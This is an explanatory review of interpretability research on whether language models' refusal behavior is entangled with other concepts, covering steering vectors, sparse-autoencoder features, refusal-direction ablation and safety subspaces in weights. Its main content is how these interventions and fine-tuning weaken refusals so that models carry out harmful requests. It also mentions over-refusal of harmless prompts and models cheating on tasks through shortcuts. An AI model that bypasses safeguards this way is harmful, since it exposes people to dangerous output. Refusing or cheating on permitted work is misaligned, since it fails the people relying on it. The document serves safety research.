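# Whether a language model's safety behavior is entangled with unrelated concepts

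## What it means for safety behavior to be entangled with other concepts

Two concepts or behaviors in a language model are entangled when changing one unintentionally changes the other. This becomes a safety problem when the behavior changed by accident is something like the model's tendency to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. For example, in *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) strengthened a concept labelled "Portugal" inside Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that Meta released for anyone to download. The model began to write in Portuguese, as expected, but it also began to carry out harmful requests that it normally refuses. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and much of the disagreement is about how models store concepts.

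### From tokens to activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from the current token and the ones before it, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If x is a token's vector at the start of a layer, then

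x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

A token's activation at a given layer is the vector that represents it there. Each layer only adds to this vector, so whatever an experimenter inserts at layer 10 is still in the input to layer 11. A single insertion at a middle layer can therefore change everything the model writes afterward.

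### Directions and where they come from

A direction is a vector in this activation space that researchers take to represent a concept or behavior. They assume that the further an activation h extends along a concept's direction v, the more of that concept is present in h. Researchers have to find these directions because nobody programs them into the model.

One way is to subtract averages. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait, say sycophancy, and the other shows its opposite. They run the model on each question twice, changing only the answer letter at the end, and record the activation at that letter:

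v = average over questions of [h(question, answer with the trait) − h(question, answer without it)]

Holding the question fixed should cancel out everything except the trait. Applying the same subtraction to harmful and harmless requests gives the refusal direction, which some researchers think is the main thing controlling whether a model refuses. A weakness of this method is that the vector also captures any other systematic difference between the two sets of examples, such as their format.

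The "Portugal" direction came from a different tool, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active parts. It turns the activation x into a much longer list z, keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and then tries to recover x:

z = TopK(W_e·x), x̂ = W_d·z

Training penalizes the gap between x and its reconstruction x̂. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a variant that keeps the number of active parts low with a penalty instead of a fixed k. Each column of the matrix W_d is a direction in the original model's activation space, called an SAE feature. Another language model, or less often a person, then examines the texts that activate the feature and writes a label for it. Goodfire trained the autoencoder in question on the activations of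 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model processed LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The label "Portugal" is a description written after that training, and it may be incomplete.

Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. A typical probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and checks whether the result passes a threshold. Its weights also form a direction, but the probe doesn't change the activations. A successful probe for deception, for example, shows that information about deception is present at the probed layer. Researchers need an intervention to test whether the model uses that information.

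### Steering

Steering is the intervention behind the Portugal case:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength. A negative α weakens the concept. Experimenters can also ablate a concept, which means removing its component from the activation: h′ = h − (v·h)v. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets the standard that a direction controls a behavior only if adding it induces the behavior and ablating it suppresses the behavior.

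Korznikov and colleagues add the vector at one layer, to every token of the prompt and answer except special formatting tokens. They set α to between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of the activations at that layer. These are large changes. If v is at right angles to h, an α equal to the length of h turns the activation by 45 degrees. An α twice that size turns it by 63 degrees and more than doubles its length.

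Experimenters therefore need a control, called the random-vector baseline. They draw random numbers, scale them to make a meaningless vector of the same size, and measure the effect of adding it. Only the part of an effect that exceeds this baseline can be attributed to the concept of Portugal. The control matters in practice because random vectors also make these models comply with some harmful requests.

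Steering along even a perfectly chosen direction may affect other concepts because of superposition. Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap slightly. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions. The three directions cannot all be at right angles, so the best arrangement spaces their lines 60 degrees apart. A push of one unit along any line then shifts the reading on each of the others by half a unit. The overlap is far smaller in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have an overlap of about 0.016 (1/√4,096). But a model may hold a very large number of concepts, and the pushes used in steering are not small.

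### Refusal, honesty and goal pursuit

"Safety behavior" covers several things that researchers measure in different ways, most often refusal. To measure refusal, experimenters give the model a set of harmful requests, often the 100 in JailbreakBench, and a second language model judges each answer. The share of requests that the model carries out is its harmful compliance rate. This rate depends on how the judge treats incoherent answers. Korznikov and colleagues instruct their judge to mark them as safe, so a vector that makes the model incoherent looks harmless by this measure. Li and colleagues put incomprehensible answers in a separate category. They also count false refusals, meaning harmless requests that the model turns down, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

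Honesty is harder to define. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) measures it with two tests. The first uses questions from TruthfulQA, which make the model choose between a true statement and a plausible false one. The second tests for "sneaking": the model has to rephrase an opinion, and a judge checks whether it has quietly changed the stance. The sneaking test is closer to what people ordinarily mean by dishonesty, because a wrong choice on TruthfulQA may only show that the model has learned a popular misconception.

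Goal pursuit concerns what a model does to get a task done, particularly whether it cheats. Testers set up a task with an illegitimate shortcut, such as a programming exercise where code can pass the tests without solving the problem, and count how often the model takes the shortcut. These rates depend heavily on the scenario the testers invented, so they are hard to compare between studies.

### Four senses of entanglement

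Papers use "entanglement" for at least four relations, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Entanglement can be geometric, meaning that two directions overlap. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. Li and colleagues use it to compare steering vectors with the refusal direction. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) make a similar comparison between SAE features. At each layer, they take the five features that best predict a harmful answer and the five that best identify the prompt's language, then average the cosine similarity between each harm feature and its nearest language feature. Once they have picked the features, they can compute the overlap without generating any text.

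Causal entanglement means that steering A changes B. Siu and colleagues put a number on it by steering one behavior and scoring the model on all the n datasets that test something else:

entanglement = √[ (1/n) · Σ (score after steering − score before)² ]

If results on two of four datasets change by 10 points and the other two don't change, the overall score is about 7. Squaring removes the sign, so a model that became more honest would get the same score as one that became less honest by the same amount. One dataset measures whether the model prefers left-leaning or right-leaning opinions, and neither counts as an improvement. A high score therefore means that the model's behavior changed a lot, but does not necessarily mean that safety got worse. The later version of the benchmark, *SteeringSafety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers nine groups of behaviors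 and 18 datasets, up from seven and 17.

The geometric measure does not settle the causal question. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that two directions at exactly right angles can still affect each other once later layers have processed the activations.

Entanglement by training means that learning A changes B. The side effect remains after training ends because the model's weights have changed, whereas steering requires an experimenter to choose a direction and keep adding the vector. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier findings that training a model on insecure code, or even on harmless data, can weaken its safeguards. When training on a narrow task causes broadly bad behavior, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

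Finally, in entanglement by meaning, A and B turn out to be related after all. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and examined what they imply for its safety-relevant behavior. If strengthening "anger" made a model behave worse, hardly anyone would call that a stray side effect, because anger does roughly the same in people and in the texts they write.

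### Why "unrelated" is a human judgment

The concept of Portugal may be related to refusal through language. The Portugal feature made the model write in Portuguese, and models that reliably refuse harmful requests in English do so less reliably in other languages. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found some evidence of this link between language and refusal inside the models. In the late layers, where the features that predict harmful answers have the strongest signal, these features overlap with language features by about 0.30 on average in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.34 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The overlap is much smaller in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, at roughly 0.08 to 0.13.

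They also, in effect, ran the Portugal experiment in reverse. When they switched off five harm features while the models answered Hindi prompts, all three models gave fewer harmful answers. Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less Hindi, while Gemma kept answering in Hindi. In another trial, they replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones, and Qwen largely stopped answering in Vietnamese.

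Some of the effect that steering with "Portugal" had on refusal in Llama may therefore come from switching out of English. This is only a guess, because Portuguese was not among the eight languages in the study. A direct test would be to give the unsteered model the same harmful requests in Portuguese and see how much of the gap in refusal disappears.

This applies to more than languages. A model learns from which pieces of text occur together, and no step of its training gives it a list of topics with safety marked as separate. When people call a concept unrelated to safety, they mean that they see no connection when they look at its label. The model may have learned one anyway, or the feature may respond to things the label leaves out. Li and colleagues found that steering models towards a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems made them harder to trick into harmful answers, and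 they take mismatches of this kind to suggest that the mechanism is "not semantic but geometric". They may well be right, but a mismatch by itself shows only that the label was a poor predictor of the effect.

There are three main explanations for cases like Portugal. The first is that safety is spread through everything the model has learned, so changing any concept risks affecting it. The second is that safety is a small, separable mechanism, and steering is imprecise and affects it by accident. The third is that safety and other concepts are connected through the character the model plays. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes training as pushing models to act like a character with human-like traits, and changing one trait may alter how that character behaves in general.

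## The view that safety is spread through everything the model has learned

People who hold this view point to how models are trained. A developer first trains a base model on an enormous amount of text, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a stage called alignment. Alignment adjusts the weights the model already uses for everything else rather than adding a new part, and it probably draws on what those weights do. To refuse a request for a nerve agent, for instance, a model has to know some chemistry, work out what the user wants and write a suitable reply. If safety depends on this much of what the model has learned, a hard push on almost any concept could disturb it, and the Portugal case needs no special explanation.

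The view also fits the fragility of safety under fine-tuning, the further training that a company gives an aligned model for its own purposes. Even harmless training examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and emergent misalignment is further evidence of this fragility. Some engineers have tried to protect safety by freezing the weights that matter most for it. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) cites two earlier studies in which this approach failed, and tests whether any part of a model serves safety alone.

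### Searching the weights

Ponkshe and colleagues worked with five open models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families. For each one they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's:

Δ_align = W_aligned − W_base

This difference contains everything that alignment changed. They then applied singular value decomposition to each weight matrix in it, a standard way of breaking a matrix into directions ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The top k directions, written as the columns of a matrix U_k, span the candidate safety subspace. Any later fine-tuning update Δ_task splits into a part inside this subspace and a part outside it:

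inside = U_k·U_kᵀ·Δ_task, outside = Δ_task − inside

Several proposed defenses depend on this kind of split. If the subspace holds only safety, a developer can discard the part of an update that lies inside it and keep the rest, and the model will learn its new task without losing its refusals.

Since alignment teaches a model more than safety, Ponkshe and colleagues built another set of subspaces from base models they had trained only on safe answers. They also made two controls of the same size, one from directions picked at random from the same decomposition and the other from directions of a random matrix.

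To see what the subspace contains, they fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. Harmful training has to change whatever makes the model safe, so if the subspace is specific to safety, the part of the update inside it should produce most of the increase in harmfulness but little of the gain in math accuracy.

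Keeping only the part of each update that lay in the top alignment directions preserved some of both the math gain and the harm. In Llama-3.2-1B, the full math update raised accuracy from 13% to 36%, and the full harmful update raised the harm score from 2.80 to 4.07. When the researchers kept only the top quarter of the alignment directions, accuracy reached 21%, against 16% and 17% for the controls, and harm reached 3.29, against 3.11 and 3.05. Yet the top directions did not contain a larger share of either update than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on behavior, good or bad.

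Llama-2-7B fits this conclusion less well. The top half of the directions accounted for 52% of the harm that full training caused, while the controls accounted for 21% and 25%. For math the gap was much smaller, 60% against 50%. This is at most a hint that the top directions are somewhat specific to harm, because in the version of the same model that the researchers safety-trained themselves, the top directions were more specific to math.

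The researchers' safety training lowered the harm score of the Llama-2-7B base model only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's alignment lowered it to 1.74. Directions from training that produced so little safety are a poor place to look for a safety subspace.

In a test closer to what a defender would do, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers. In Llama-2-7B, this raised math accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. They then removed the part of the update that lay along the top alignment directions, hoping to reduce harm while preserving math accuracy, but both fell. Removing these directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, for about the same reduction in harm.

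Perhaps the safety subspace lies somewhere else in the weights. To check, they took the main directions of two updates, Q_A and Q_B, and measured how far they overlap:

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ·Q_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

Here k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions, and the result runs from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 1 when one contains the other. Alignment training makes a model safer and harmful training makes it less safe, so if safety had its own region of the weights, both updates should change that region. Their overlap was not the largest of the three pairs in any layer of any model. For the aligned models, the math and harmful updates overlapped most.

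That last result could also arise because both fine-tuning updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training recipe, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer process. But this doesn't explain why, in the safety-trained models, the math update overlapped most with the safety update.

The main findings recurred in a Llama-3.2-1B model aligned by a different method, direct preference optimization, and in one Qwen model when the researchers restricted the projections to single layers. In two Qwen models, general knowledge stayed level throughout and refusals of harmless prompts stayed at 6% or below, so neither general damage nor blanket refusal explains the changes in harm.

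### The same search in the activations

Weights might overlap even if the activations they produce do not, so Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same overlap measure to activations. They gave the models 5,000 math problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, and recorded the activation at the last generated token. If harmful prompts produced distinctive activations, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than either does with math. In some models, harmful prompts overlapped more with math than with the other harmful set.

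This is weaker evidence than the weight experiments, because the measure compares only the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts vary along the same 100 directions, and each group also has one small direction of its own. The overlap would be 100/101, or 0.99, yet a probe using the two extra directions could tell the groups apart every time. The refusal direction, which is the difference between the groups' average activations, likewise need not be among the directions of greatest variation.

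Later work suggests that a model's internal features do distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a filter for Qwen3.5-4B-Base that averages a prompt's SAE features and compares the result with the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They used it to switch on a refusal-steering method only for risky prompts. With the filter, unintended changes to the model's other outputs fell from 26.4% to 0.1%, while the harmful compliance rate barely changed (26.3% to 26.7%). The filter would be unlikely to work this well if the model represented both kinds of prompt in the same way.

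### Strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini

The other main evidence for the view comes from steering. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, safer without retraining it. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after layer six. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. They collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal and tested which of them increased refusals on other unsafe prompts. Feature 22373 increased them the most.

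They strengthened it by clamping, which means fixing the feature's value at a constant c whatever the text. In terms of the activation h, the feature's normal value z and its direction d, this amounts to

h′ = h + (c − z)·d

so clamping is steering with a strength that adjusts itself at each token. The table gives their results for two values of c. WildGuard and XSTest are collections of safe and unsafe prompts, Crescendo is an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several turns, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

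| Measure | No steering | c = 10 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Unsafe prompts refused, XSTest | 90.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
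| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The extra refusals of safe prompts are expected, but the results in the last three rows are surprising because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a benchmark question. Instead, it got more questions wrong in every category of MMLU, including math, and chose answer C far more often than before. Running the model through the SAE without steering left the scores about the same, so the SAE itself did not cause the drop. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trade-off.

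The view gets further support from an experiment with a different method, in which the researchers looked for a way to improve safety without reducing the model's other abilities and didn't find one. They made some of the model's attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention part, concentrate on a safety instruction in the prompt. With the 64 heads that did most to reduce toxic answers, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 69.5% to 91.6%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 56.3%. When they chose only from heads that barely affected a multiple-choice test, refusals hardly rose, reaching 70.8%.

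However, when O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature for Western philosophy in the same way, accuracy could fall even further than with the refusal feature, which counts against reading their results as specific to safety. In one case, the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The simpler explanation, and the one the researchers prefer, is that this way of steering damages models whichever feature is strengthened. The result is also compatible with the view that everything in a model is spread out, since philosophy would be spread out too.

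The effects of clamping a refusal feature depend heavily on the value it is clamped at. When the researchers clamped feature 22373 and one other refusal feature at 4 instead of 12, attacks that append an optimized string of characters to a harmful request succeeded 13% of the time, down from 54%. MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores rose slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, clamping a refusal feature at 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 60% to 73%, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 79% to 81%. At 3.0, refusals reached 82%, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 7%. If refusal and arithmetic relied on the same mechanisms throughout, some of that loss should have appeared at the lower setting. The drop looks more like the result of pushing activations far outside their normal range.

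These experiments date from 2024 and used small SAEs, and later work has mostly found smaller side effects. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) altered small sets of refusal features and saw mostly minor losses in reasoning, although they were weakening refusal rather than strengthening it. In SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues also found only a small effect on reasoning. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes earlier disappointing results to the choice of features, because some features mainly respond to the input and have little effect on the output. That explains weak steering better than it explains lost accuracy, since O'Brien and colleagues had already chosen their feature for its effect on refusals.

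Steering a model toward refusal can still weaken its other abilities. Ding and colleagues suppress features that support a harmful answer and strengthen features for refusal. Applied to every prompt, their method lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 40.0% to 35.1%. Their filter restored both scores almost exactly, and O'Brien and colleagues had recovered most of their own losses by steering only when a classifier judged a prompt unsafe. This solves much of the practical problem by leaving harmless prompts alone, so it doesn't show that steering can strengthen refusal without disturbing other abilities while it is active.

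### From "spread out" to "inseparable"

Ponkshe and colleagues tested linear subspaces, mostly ones built from the largest weight changes, and they acknowledge that they did not explore nonlinear structure. They call safety "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model", which comes close to saying that nobody can isolate it from the rest of a model, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. A model could have a small circuit that detects harmful intent and triggers a refusal, and training that circuit could still change the weights in directions that math training also uses.

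They also accept that a single direction may strongly control refusal in a given model and layer. But they reject the further assumption that such directions form a stable subspace that concerns only safety and survives more training. So their results don't contradict the success of refusal steering, and they don't explain the Portugal case by themselves.

Whether a signal looks spread out can also depend on the coordinates researchers use to describe a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors keep most of their effect when about 40% of their entries, chosen at random, are set to zero, so the signal is redundant across many dimensions. Yet vectors from different methods agree on a small set of dimensions that matter most. Even a vector with equal numbers in all 4,096 positions, which is as spread out as a vector can be, is still one direction.

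The same may be true of weights. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) proposes a way to split them into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant components. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested how much a change of coordinates helps. They agree with Ponkshe and colleagues that safety is diffuse in the ordinary coordinates, where each number is one weight. So they rotated the weight matrices to line up with the activations that harmful prompts and refusals produce, froze the coefficients to which refusals were most sensitive, and fine-tuned the rest. After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B had a harmful compliance rate of 53.8%, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of attack. Freezing half of the original weights reduced the rate to 18.4%, and freezing a tenth of the rotated coefficients reduced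 it to 14.7%.

Some of Kim and colleagues' other results support the view that safety is spread out. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on math, two existing defenses, AsFT and SafeDelta, cut harmful compliance from 20.8% to below 6% but also cut math accuracy from 41% to about 20%, the kind of trade-off Ponkshe and colleagues predicted. Their own method reduced compliance to 6.9% and kept accuracy at 39%, which is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off. The rotation explains only part of this result, because freezing the most safety-sensitive weights in the original coordinates already gave 9.2% compliance and 40% accuracy. The result also doesn't show that the protected coefficients serve only safety, since they may also support abilities that the model didn't need to change to learn grade-school math.

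## The view that safety is a small, separable mechanism

The opposing view starts with refusal and holds that a model's decision to refuse passes through one small signal that researchers can identify. Other things the model has learned may influence the signal without being part of it. When steering a model with an unrelated concept changes its refusals, people who hold this view attribute the change to the steering method.

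They could explain the Portugal case with some arithmetic. Before each attention or feed-forward part uses an activation, the model rescales it to a standard length. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector α times as long as the activation, at right angles to both the activation and the refusal direction. Rescaling then multiplies whatever refusal signal was present by

1/√(1 + α²)

which is 0.71 for α = 1 and 0.45 for α = 2. A vector with no connection to safety could therefore cut the signal by more than half. A random vector of the same size would do the same, which fits the finding that random vectors also make models comply with some harmful requests. This is only a sketch, because later layers may respond to the added vector in other ways.

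### One direction in thirteen models

The best-known evidence for this view is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found in each model a single direction in its activations that controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For instance, with the direction strengthened, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

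Suppressing refusal left most other abilities almost intact. In Llama-3 70B, MMLU accuracy went from 79.9% to 79.8% and GSM8K accuracy from 91.2% to 90.8%. If refusal relied on the same mechanisms as general knowledge or arithmetic, suppressing it should have damaged those abilities too. The much larger losses that O'Brien and colleagues saw in Phi-3 Mini therefore probably came from steering too hard.

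The exception was TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse. Part of the loss also came from the choice of refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions with fewer side effects and reduced the loss by 40% on average across seven models. In Gemma-2-9B, it shrank from 8.3 points to 4.4. Nobody knows whether a better direction would remove the rest.

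### How many directions refusal needs

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* turns the single-direction claim into something testable. Let S(k) be the share of answers in which steering with k directions has the intended effect and the answer stays coherent. A behavior has steering dimensionality t if

S(k+1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

both when steering induces the behavior and when it suppresses it. In other words, extra directions help up to t and add little after that.

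The researchers compared two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For refusal that comes from safety training, they contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. For refusal in general contexts, they contrasted refusing and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. They used 200 contrasting pairs for each kind and extracted one, two, three or five directions by three standard methods. They then tested the directions on sets of 50 requests.

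Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models. A single direction induced and suppressed it about as well as five did, although one of the three methods failed to find such a direction in Llama. Even five directions did not reliably control general refusal. Attempts to suppress it failed in all four of Llama's test settings, and in Qwen they changed refusals but made the answers much less coherent. The safety directions also had little effect when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions. The models therefore seem to have a specific response to harmful requests that is largely distinct from their general ability to refuse.

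Some of this contrast may come from the method. In Qwen, suppressing three or five safety directions also damaged coherence, so the damage isn't unique to general refusal. The researchers also took the safety directions from the end of a request but the general ones from the end of a finished answer, long after the refusal was determined. The general directions may have failed because they came from the wrong position in the text. This problem doesn't affect the finding that safety directions had little influence on instructed refusals.

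Wollschläger and colleagues object that one direction being enough to control refusal doesn't mean there is only one. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures also controlled refusal. They also found several directions that barely affect each other, even after later layers have processed the activations. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of these directions on refusal were additive, which suggests that they belong to separate mechanisms.

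Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from refusing to write hate speech to turning down a question that lacks necessary information. These directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised refusals from half of a mixed set of prompts to at least 92%, including harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, a direction from requests that treat the model as a person made the model stress that it wasn't human. Joad and colleagues trace this pattern to a small core of SAE features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others for particular topics and styles.

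When a model refuses nearly everything, though, the directions' effects can differ only slightly. Suppressing the safety direction distinguished them more clearly, leaving roughly 30% to 50% of the non-safety refusals in place.

The claim that safety is a single direction is therefore too simple, but the broader view largely holds without it. Five directions would still be a small mechanism among the 5,120 dimensions in Qwen2.5-14B. Whether the mechanism is also separate from the rest of the model depends on what feeds into it.

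### What feeds the refusal direction

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a write-up of a short research project on Gemma-2-2B-IT, investigates how the model produces its refusal signal. It starts from a three-stage account in which early and middle layers assess the request, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn a strong signal into a written refusal.

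To study the assessment, they measured the refusal signal at layer 15 and calculated which changes at layer 5 would raise it most. If r is the refusal direction and h₅ and h₁₅ are the activations at the two layers, this is the gradient

g = ∂(r·h₁₅)/∂h₅

The score for an SAE feature with direction d is the sum of g·d over the prompt's tokens. A high score means that strengthening the feature slightly should push the model toward refusing.

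One prompt was a request for a strategy for hugging a person, which the model normally provides. The two highest-scoring features were for sexual content and sexual violence, in that order. For a question about testing a new bacterium in the lab, the top features included "death" and "infectious disease", and for a question about getting a client to pay, they included "scam". Strengthening several of these features only while the model processed the prompt made it refuse, often for a matching reason. With the scam feature, it declined to explain how to scam people. Features for greetings and farewells had negative scores on the hugging prompt, so strengthening them should make a refusal less likely.

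As a reader commented under the post, the matching reasons are weak evidence, since a model may refuse first and invent a justification afterward. The steering effects don't depend on those reasons. But the authors wrote the three borderline prompts by hand and chose layer 5 arbitrarily, so they showed that ordinary concepts can contribute to refusal, but not how often they do.

The refusal mechanism may therefore be separable while its inputs draw on the model's general knowledge. Steering with an ordinary concept could change what the model takes a request to be about, and an intact refusal mechanism could then refuse a harmless request or fail to refuse a harmful one. Isolating the refusal direction more precisely wouldn't prevent these errors.

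### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Recognizing that a request is harmful may be separate from refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. When the model accepted a harmful instruction, its activations resembled those for other harmful instructions at the first position, but those for other accepted instructions at the second.

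To test causation, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering a harmless prompt along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at no. Without the added question, steering along either direction made the model refuse. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, as one would expect if many inputs led to a common response.

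*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the two representations are also partially distinct in longer conversations. The causal evidence is less consistent. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered Qwen2.5-14B along a harm direction and flipped 33% of the model's judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect disappeared in a stricter test with a random-vector control.

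Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment tested how much of a model's moral understanding goes into its refusals. It used 42 pairs of closely matched requests that led OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, to opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between the requests in each pair, first in full and then only along the top k directions that represent moral content. The table shows how much of the full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced.

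| Moral directions swapped (k) | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Effect on refusal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Moral judgment kept changing as the swap widened, but refusal leveled off near 33%, the level reached with a single harm direction. Suppressing refusal in this model also barely changed its accuracy on moral judgments (73% against 75%). Refusal in OLMo-3 thus seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the model's information about right and wrong. The evidence is weak, however, because OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, and with 42 pairs the confidence interval for the difference between the effects on moral judgment and on refusal includes zero.

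Llama-3.1-8B behaved quite differently. Swapping moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Suppressing refusal lowered accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while suppressing random directions left it at 75%. The separable-mechanism view is therefore weakest for the model that Korznikov and colleagues steered with "Portugal", which is the model whose behavior it most needs to explain.

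### Separating harmful answers and single topics

Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace of the weights that served safety alone. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for individual weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers. They scored each weight W by

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model considers that answer unlikely. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the answer less likely. They took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

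Removing only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer in all three Llama and Qwen models in the main experiments, even under attacks that bypass refusal. General abilities mostly survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Removing weights that the researchers identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech and other harms. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

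Some of this selectivity is built in, because the procedure excludes weights that matter for ordinary tasks. But the same procedure couldn't isolate factual knowledge, so it doesn't make every ability look separable. The separation was also clearer in aligned models than in their base versions, which suggests that alignment training creates much of it. These findings don't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, because the critical weights don't work alone. Orgad and colleagues found that keeping only those weights destroys the model. They also saw some spillover, with the altered models refusing more harmless questions about finance.

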